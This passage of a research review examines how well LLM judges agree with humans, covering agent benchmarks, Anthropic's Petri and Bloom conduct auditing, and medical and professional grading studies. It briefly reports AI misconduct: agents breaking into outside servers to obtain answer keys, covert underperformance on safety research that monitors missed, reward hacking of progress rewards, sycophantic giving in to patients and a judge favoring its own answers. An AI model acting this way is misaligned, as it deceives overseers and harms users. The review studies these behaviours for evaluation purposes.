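Across the 30 combinations of method and model, a judge's F1 had a rank correlation of 0.90 with how well it reproduced the human ranking of agents. Precision alone had a correlation of zero. A judge that rarely labels a trajectory successful can have high precision but miss so many successes that its success counts are a poor basis for comparing agents.

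To test judges as a source of rewards, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter phone agent on easy tasks from AndroidWorld, a benchmark that checks an agent's work by inspecting the phone's state.

| Source of the reward | Accuracy against human labels | Agent's best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checks | 94.6% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% |
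| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 39.9% |

More accurate rewards produced better agents, but the measured lead of the rule-based checks is probably too large. Those checks came from AndroidWorld and also measured the final success rates, so the agent trained with them learned from the test's exact criteria, including their quirks. The comparison among the three judges doesn't have this problem.

GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate, but GPT-5.2's precision was 93.7% and Qwen's was 80.2%. The agent trained on GPT-5.2's rewards did slightly better than the one trained on Qwen's, which fits the idea that approving failures does more harm in training than rejecting successes. But the evidence is thin. The two agents tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training, and Wang, Gu and colleagues call the result suggestive.

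The 94.6% figure also shows how much rule-based checks vary. Checking whether the alarm is set on the phone is a much better test than checking whether a sentence matches a stored answer word for word. Developers who can check the state directly have little reason to prefer a judge.

### Whole runs and single steps

Grading only the outcome gives an agent that failed at the last step the same zero as one that failed at the first. It can also reward an agent for getting the right result in the wrong way. According to Wang, Zhang and colleagues, agents in an OpenAI security incident broke into outside servers to get restricted information such as answer keys. Grading each step could address both problems, if judges can do it.

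*iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of judging agents that work on a simulated iPhone holding a fictional user's messages, bank records and travel plans. One judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, read each whole trajectory. A second version saw one step at a time and marked which criteria that step met, and a criterion counted if any step met it. On 128 runs by Claude Opus 4.6, the whole-trajectory judge agreed 89% of the time with people about whether the agent had succeeded (kappa 0.77), and the step-by-step version agreed 80% of the time (kappa 0.61).

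The step-by-step judge was too lenient, wrongly crediting 188 criteria, compared with 79 for the other judge. Every extra check is another chance for a mistake, as in step-by-step grading of proofs. A criterion counted as met if the judge credited it on any step, so later steps could not undo a mistaken credit.

*OSWorld-Pro*, from September 2026, has the judge label every step while reading the whole trajectory. It covers 305 long computer tasks, which the researchers divided into 2,814 subgoals that the agent must complete in order. People supplied 67,264 labels, which took 5 to 20 hours per task. The best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum reasoning effort, cost about 80 cents per task. The table compares this judge with a second human labeler. The first four rows average the F1 scores for "yes" and "no," so that the rarer answer counts as much as the common one. The last row is raw agreement.

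| Question | GPT-5.6 Sol | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is this step aimed at? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Is that subgoal possible here? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Does the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |
| Did the agent ever complete the subgoal? | 94.1 | 95.6 |

The judge is nearly as good as a person at recognizing when something is done, but much worse at recognizing whether the agent is making progress. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suspect that progress and feasibility are more subjective. That may be part of the reason, but people still agreed with each other well on both, so there is a consistent standard for a judge to learn.

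More reasoning made the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, worse at spotting impossible subgoals. People marked 15.3% of the labels as aimed at an impossible subgoal, for instance because the menu option didn't exist. GPT-5.6 Sol marked 9.7% that way with reasoning off and 5.1% at maximum effort.

The researchers suggest using step labels as training rewards in future. On these figures, rewarding completed subgoals looks reasonable. Rewarding each step that "makes progress" would be risky, because an agent could earn rewards by taking many steps that only look like progress.

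### A larger judge can be a worse one

Jang and colleagues also had five other models judge the same 128 runs.

| Judge | Kappa with people | Share of runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.79 | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.77 | 39.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.72 | 35.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68 | 30.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.67 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 20.3% |

With 128 runs, each kappa has a standard error of roughly 0.06 to 0.08, so the top five could easily rank differently in another sample. GPT-5.4 is clearly lower. It rejected 27 runs that people had passed and approved only one that they had failed, which looks more like excessive strictness than a lack of ability. The prompt defines success as achieving the goal "fully and completely," and GPT-5.4 may have applied that more literally than the people did. If so, rewording the prompt might help more than changing the model.

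None of this suggests self-preference. Claude Opus 4.6 was the second-strictest judge even though it was judging its own runs. Gemini passed a smaller share of the Claude runs than GPT-5.4 Mini did, but a slightly larger share of the runs by GPT models. *OSWorld-Pro* notes that GPT-5.6 Sol scored four other models above itself, which is weaker evidence against self-preference because a judge can inflate its own score and still rank itself fifth.

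A judge's agreement with human labels on one agent's runs may not hold for another's. The usual judge's kappa fell from 0.77 to 0.49 on 32 runs by Gemini 3 Flash and to 0.60 on 32 runs by GPT-5.4 Mini. The samples are small and only one person labeled each run, but a developer who has validated a judge on one agent should probably check it again before using it to compare several agents.

### Judging conduct

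An agent can complete its task and still do something it shouldn't along the way. Judges are much less reliable at detecting these side effects than at judging whether the task was completed. In *AgentRewardBench*, about 13 of every 14 side-effect warnings from GPT-4o mini were false alarms, regardless of what it saw of the final page.

Anthropic nevertheless relies on AI judges of conduct to test its models. Its open-source tool Petri gives an "auditor" model a short instruction about what to investigate, and the auditor then plays the user and simulates the agent's tools. A judge model scores the transcript for behaviors such as deception, and people review the most worrying cases. Anthropic says it has used Petri as part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

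Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 each score every transcript, producing 1,086 scores per tested model. Using judges from three developers guards against one judge favoring models from its own developer, but the announcement doesn't report how closely the judges' scores matched human ones. Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, since their absolute level depends on the chosen scenarios.

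Bloom, a related tool, measures how often one chosen behavior occurs. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) labeled 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. The researchers had refined their prompts by studying these two models' mistakes, which they acknowledge probably helped the models' results. With so few transcripts, the true correlation for Opus 4.1 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.74 to 0.93.

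A judge that scores every transcript too high can also still have a high rank correlation with human labelers. This matters because Bloom's main metric is the share of transcripts scoring at least 7 out of 10. It is therefore more reassuring that Claude Opus 4.1 and the human labelers agreed most consistently on the highest and lowest scores.

Gupta and colleagues ran another check that needs no human scores. They secretly instructed models to show ten odd behaviors and tested whether Bloom could distinguish them from ordinary models. It could for every behavior except self-promotion, and the transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself just as much.

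### What these checks can miss

Later work with Petri has validated some of its scores but not others. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) uses judges to detect when a model mentions that it is being tested. The researchers compared the judges' verdicts with human labels on 65 transcripts, but chose only transcripts that at least one version of the judge had flagged, so the comparison can reveal false alarms but not cases that every version missed. They acknowledge that Petri's overall "concerning" score depends on unvalidated judgments.

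Judges also see only the reasoning that a developer reveals. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.6's transcripts always included its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.8's included summaries of its reasoning, and GPT-5.5's sometimes had neither. A model whose reasoning is hidden could look less aware of being tested simply because the judge has less to read.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its monitors had mostly missed a model's covert underperformance on safety research.

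Comparing judges with one another is cheaper than collecting human judgments, and it can expose an outlier. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), three models scored the same transcripts for harmful compliance, reward hacking and sycophancy. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 ranked the transcripts very similarly, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.92, while MiniMax M2.5's correlations with the other two were only 0.60 to 0.73. These correlations don't show which judge is right, since the two that agree may share a mistake.

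Even a human check of a judge can be hard to interpret. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) studies agents that do more than their users asked for. An annotator who couldn't see the judges' verdicts reviewed ten transcripts for each of three narrow judges, and one judge matched the annotator on 7 of 10. With so few transcripts, its true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%, and the researchers say they meant the check only to catch serious problems. They attribute disagreement to the annotator misreading the rubric, not to an error by the judge. They may be right, but if a careful person can misread the rubric, a different judge could too.

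## Agreement with physicians and other professionals

Early evidence on LLM judges in professional fields was discouraging. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared an LLM judge with ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists, using 25 prompts written for each field. The judge and the professionals each picked the better of two answers. The judge agreed with the dietitians 68% of the time and with the psychologists 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

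Whether 68% agreement is poor depends on how often two dietitians would agree with each other. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed with each other on 73% to 77% of general comparisons. If dietitians are about as consistent, the judge's 68% is five to nine points below the rate at which two of them would agree.

A larger study suggested that model judges resemble non-experts more than experts. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, tested 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, their collection of 20 datasets with human ratings. When the ratings were on a scale, every model correlated better with non-experts than with experts. They speculate that non-experts rely on surface features, as models may, while experts apply stricter standards. But the two groups mostly rated different datasets, so the experts may have had harder tasks. Both groups rated one set of conversations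 for safety, and GPT-4o agreed about equally badly with each, with kappas of −0.20 and −0.22.

On a medical safety dataset, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.01. Part of the problem was that many models gave explanations instead of verdicts, and the researchers replaced each missing verdict with a random one, which pulls kappa toward zero. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Close matches on narrow questions

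Newer judges have matched physicians when the question was specific enough. For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), physicians broke each expected answer into separate criteria and linked every medical claim to a passage in a source. In the hardest part of this Chinese-language benchmark, a model has to work out what is wrong with a patient from a lab report. An automated grader and three physicians who hadn't written the criteria checked 159 answers, which required 1,296 judgments.

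The grader's kappa with the physicians' majority vote was 0.861. The physicians averaged 0.810 when each was compared with the other two, with a fourth physician settling disagreements. This comparison is fairer than most because no physician is measured against a standard that includes their own vote. The next table breaks the results down by type of criterion, using the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met."

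| Type of criterion | Grader | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculation | 0.968 | 0.962 |
| Identifying clinical information | 0.912 | 0.873 |
| Finding the relevant evidence | 0.902 | 0.871 |
| Recommending what to do | 0.873 | 0.809 |
| Applying the evidence to the patient | 0.848 | 0.801 |
| Avoiding critical errors | 0.906 | 0.930 |

The physicians did better only on critical errors, where a mistake by the grader matters most, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance. The physicians and the grader both did worst or nearly worst on applying evidence to the patient. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous criteria and don't count the grader's lead there as an advantage. All the answers came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the grader might do worse on another model's answers.

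*SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models playing an emergency physician would give in to a persistent patient. Another model played the patient and demanded opioids for back pain, antibiotics for a viral sinus infection or a CT scan for a headache, none of which the guidelines recommend in these cases. Three inexpensive models judged the 1,425 conversations by majority vote, and two physicians labeled 95 of them.

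The panel's kappas with the two physicians on whether the model gave in were 0.957 and 0.936, and the physicians' kappa with each other was 0.936. These figures correspond to two or three disagreements in 95 conversations.

The same panel was worse at judging how well a model refused. It called 55.8% of the conversations appropriate refusals, compared with 49.5% and 44.2% for the physicians. The physicians marked 5.3% and 10.5% as avoiding the request without a clear answer, a label the panel never gave. One of its members, Gemini 2.5 Flash, used that label for 7.4% of the conversations, but the other two outvoted it every time. A judge can find the sentence in which a model agrees to order a scan, but to detect avoidance it has to notice that a clear answer is missing.

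### Scoring clinical reasoning

Judges are less reliable when they score the quality of a physician's or model's reasoning. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,217 scores that 11 physicians had given in seven studies, then had eight models score the answers using the published rubrics. The table shows how often the best model matched the physicians' scores.

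| Case set | Best model | Physicians with each other |
|---|---|---|
| NEJM Healer | Claude Opus 4.6, 82% | 77% |
| Emergency department | Claude Opus 4.6, 91% | 88% |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 68% | 67% |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* case conferences | GPT-5, 87% | 92% |
| Grey Matters management cases | Claude Opus 4.6, 84% | 95% |

No model matched the physicians on all five sets. The table overstates the judges' performance because it shows the best judge for each row, chosen after the results were known. On the landmark cases, GPT-5 agreed with physicians only 30% of the time and Claude 28%.

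Exact agreement is a harsh measure for the landmark cases because their rubric has 19 points, and a judge that is one point off gets no credit. Qwen3-32B, an open model, gave the exact score only 46% of the time, but its quadratic weighted kappa was 0.62, which means many of its misses were small.

No judge was consistently harsh or lenient, either. Claude scored the case-conference answers lower than the physicians did (an average of 71%, compared with 88%) but scored the emergency answers higher (82%, compared with 78%). Adding a fixed number of points to Claude's scores would therefore correct the case-conference scores but make the emergency scores worse.

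### Ranking clinical tools

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, compared language-model judges with 149 specialists on 620 questions that physicians had asked while treating patients. The specialists compared answers from OpenEvidence, a tool for clinicians, with those from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Each specialist saw only questions from their own specialty and rated each pair of answers on accuracy, clinical usefulness, source quality, ease of verification and completeness. The three general models then judged the same pairs.

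The judges usually agreed with the specialists that OpenEvidence was best but ranked the other systems differently. Feng and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau. If a judge puts $C$ pairs of systems in the same order as the specialists and $D$ pairs in the opposite order,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Four systems make six pairs, so the five ratings give 30 pairs. If there were no ties, the reported averages correspond to these counts.

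| Judge | Average tau | Pairs in the specialists' order, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 |
| Panel | −0.067 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 |

The specialists ranked GPT-5.5 last on all five ratings. As a judge, GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers, especially on accuracy and usefulness, which helps explain its negative correlation. The panel did worse than Gemini or Claude alone, so adding judges does not protect against a strong preference in one of them.

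Some of the mismatch does not reflect errors by the judges. The specialists' margins on accuracy for Claude and Gemini were −1.5% and −2.1%, effectively a tie, so a judge that reversed the two would be penalized for a very small difference. Individual specialists also often disagreed. Two who rated the same pair were within one point of each other on a 5-point scale about 75% of the time, with weighted kappas of 0.23 to 0.38 for four of the ratings and 0.09 for ease of verification. The specialists' overall ranking is much more stable than any one specialist's opinion because it averages over hundreds of comparisons.

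Feng and colleagues call the judges overconfident because they gave the winning systems larger margins than the specialists did. Part of that difference may only reflect the judges' greater consistency.

The judges agreed with the specialists most on completeness, where both tended to prefer longer answers. The specialists also tended to rate longer answers as more accurate.

OpenEvidence supplied the questions and ran the survey, and only 149 of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed it. Physicians without an OpenEvidence account also preferred its answers, though by a smaller margin. The language-model judges also mostly ranked OpenEvidence first, which gives some further reassurance about that result.

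Williams and colleagues (2026) found similarly uneven agreement when they compared five judges with clinicians, according to *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026). The best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of the 11 criteria, and combining judges helped little. Bokov and colleagues recommend checking a judge separately on every criterion, since a judge that recognizes factual errors may still be poor at assessing treatment.

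### How often physicians disagree

OpenAI's HealthBench, the medical benchmark that several rubric experiments used for training and testing, has the largest published record of physicians judging the same answers. When OpenAI released the benchmark in 2025, the company reported that its GPT-4.1 grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examined how high a standard agreement among physicians is.

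The data contain 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a particular criterion. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Physicians said "met" 77% of the time, so two of them voting independently would agree on about 65% of cases by chance. If every case had two raters, the physicians' kappa would be about 0.36. Agreeing with physicians as well as they agree with each other is therefore a fairly low standard for a grader.

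Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so harsh or lenient physicians were not the main cause of the disagreement. Removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. The choice of criterion explained 4% to 7% of the variation in disagreement. Most of that variation seems to depend on the particular answer, and physicians split most often on answers of borderline quality.

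The paper emphasizes that 81.8% of the variation in verdicts remained after accounting for the physician and the criterion. This remainder also includes ordinary differences between good and bad answers, on which physicians agree, so it isn't a measure of disagreement. The paper's separate analysis of disagreement is better evidence for its conclusion.

Missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation made the odds that physicians disagreed about 2.5 times as high, while medical questions with no settled answer didn't raise them. Adding the missing details to test cases might therefore make physicians more consistent, though these problems explain only about 3% of the variation. Physicians disagreed most about criteria for whether a model should have asked for more information, on 30% of cases.

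### Are judges too lenient or too strict about safety?

Two studies from July 2026 reached opposite conclusions about safety. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in HealthBench conversations and had four models answer what was left. An answer counted as safe if it acknowledged the gap, expressed suitable uncertainty or asked a question. All four judges approved more answers than the stricter of two independent clinicians did.

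In *PatientAgentBench*, an Amazon study (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), AI agents booked appointments, requested refills and answered questions for simulated patients. Two judges scored each conversation and were stricter than clinicians on safety.

| | Afrasyab | Vatanparvar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample checked by clinicians | 50 answers | 75 conversations |
| Rubric | One yes-or-no criterion | 102 criteria behind six scores from 1 to 5 |
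| Clinicians | Two independent, plus the author | Eight, three of whom scored safety |
| Clinicians' agreement with each other | 74%, kappa 0.47 (the independent two) | 63–93% within one point, depending on the score |
| Judges' agreement with clinicians | Kappa 0.26–0.55 with the stricter clinician | 79% within one point on safety |
| Direction of the difference | Judges approved 66–84%, clinicians 52% and 70% | Judges scored safety 0.95 points lower |

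The choice of judges can't explain the conflict, because Amazon's two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were also the two most lenient in Afrasyab's study.

The rubrics are a more likely explanation. Afrasyab's judges had to decide whether an answer expressed enough uncertainty, and a judge may accept a routine caveat that a clinician finds inadequate. Amazon's rubric lists failures that require the lowest score, such as omitting crisis resources in a mental health emergency. A judge will probably apply such a rule literally, whereas a clinician may make allowances for an otherwise good conversation. Nobody has tested this explanation by giving both rubrics to the same judges and clinicians.

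Neither result is firm enough to show that judges are generally lenient or strict. In Afrasyab's study, only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician, who approved 70% of the answers. The 50 answers came from 33 shortened prompts. Of these prompts, 24 stopped mid-word and 14 could still be answered as they stood. However, the gap between the judges and the clinicians' majority view was wider on the prompts that Afrasyab considered valid tests.

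In the Amazon study, agreement within one point is a lenient measure, because a judge that scored every conversation one point too low would still have perfect agreement. The clinicians themselves needed three practice rounds to align their scoring. They scored too generously at first and then overcorrected.

Vatanparvar and colleagues consider strictness desirable because the judges are more likely to flag a problem than to miss one. That is reasonable if a person reviews the flagged conversations. But the pass mark is 3, so a penalty of nearly one point can fail an agent that clinicians consider adequate. Using the scores as training rewards could also make the agent too cautious.

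### Omissions in clinical notes

Judges have particular trouble noticing what an answer leaves out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studied this with AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and draft the note. In three audits by people, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in such notes.

Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes, each with one intact note and one that had a fact removed, added or altered. The judge reads the transcript and scores both notes, and it succeeds if it scores the flawed one lower. Eight versions of the judge succeeded on 79% to 94% of pairs with added or altered facts but only 50% to 63% of those with omissions. Guessing would give 50%. When shown one note at a time, none of the eight flagged incomplete notes reliably more often than complete ones.

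Physicians don't seem to share this weakness. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing notes caught omissions about as often as objective errors.

The researchers' explanation is that an added fact gives the judge text to check against the transcript, while an omission leaves nothing to check. Rewording the prompt, taking a vote and optimizing the prompt automatically changed how many notes the judges flagged, but didn't help them tell complete notes from incomplete ones. Listing the facts in the transcript and then checking the note for each one did help, since the judge then had specific facts to look for.

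Two versions of this method had limited success. A pipeline that checked each fact separately caught 24.6% of the incomplete notes and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete ones. A single prompt with the same steps caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%, at about a tenth of the cost per note. A physician who co-wrote the study reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which method had given which verdict, and sided with the pipeline every time. Both versions failed when a fact missing from one section appeared in another, which is common in real notes.

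Using an ordinary judge's scores as rewards to train a scribe would be risky. The judge might mark any fact in a note as wrong, but leaving a fact out usually doesn't lower the score. A policy trained this way could therefore learn to write short, accurate notes that omit an allergy.

### Professional work outside medicine

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) covers tasks from 44 occupations, with work products such as legal briefs and engineering plans. Professionals in each field compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. OpenAI also built an automated grader to predict their verdicts. It agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, while they agreed with each other 71% of the time. The gap is small for such varied work, but OpenAI doesn't consider the grader reliable enough to replace them. These rates are averages across all the occupations, so they don't show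 how well the grader judges a legal brief.

JUDGE-BENCH includes expert ratings of translations. On English-to-German translations from 2020, GPT-4o's scores had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the experts' combined ratings, compared with 0.81 for a single human rater. For Chinese to English, the figures were 0.54 and 0.62. On translations from 2023, GPT-4o's correlations fell to 0.22 for English to German and 0.17 for Chinese to English, possibly because translation systems had improved and were making subtler mistakes.

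### Criteria, reference answers and graded examples

Specific criteria make judges more consistent. Fox and colleagues had two leading models rate how important various clinical details were, and the models' kappa was only 0.18. Two models given a written rubric that defined the grades reached 0.66. The researchers also changed one of the models and the set of details, so the rubric may not explain the whole increase. A clinician outside the study later applied the same rubric to 12 findings, gave the same grade on nine, and differed by one grade on the other three.

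Zhao and colleagues' criteria specify more because each one covers a single claim and comes with its source. A rubric can leave much of a physician's standard unstated. Buckley and colleagues' judges also had written rubrics, but their scores still differed from physicians' scores and from one another's.

Examples of physicians' scoring can raise a judge's agreement with physicians. Buckley and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on between 2 and 46 graded cases per task. Its agreement with physicians rose from 82% to 92% on the case conferences and from 46% to 61% on the landmark cases, where the training data was 93 scored answers from only two cases. Putting five graded examples in the prompt was less reliable, and lowered agreement on the NEJM Healer cases from 76% to 67%. Fine-tuning also teaches the judge the habits of the physicians who graded the examples, including any leniency, so a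 hospital with different standards would need its own examples.

A reference answer helps a judge when it is correct. Given reference answers, the best judges in Han and colleagues' study matched experts at grading short answers. But even a professional's work can be a poor reference. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public datasets with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one significant discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 and 7.1 per note in the two datasets. A judge that used these notes as references could penalize an AI scribe for recording something the clinician had left out.

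Agreement with physicians also can't fix a rubric that rewards the wrong thing. Buckley and colleagues showed GPT-5 only the first 50 tokens (about 40 words) of each landmark case and had their fine-tuned judge score its answers. GPT-5 still earned at least 80% of the available points on all four cases. The researchers suspect that such rubrics reward good guesses as well as sound reasoning. If so, a physician following the rubric would award many of the same points.
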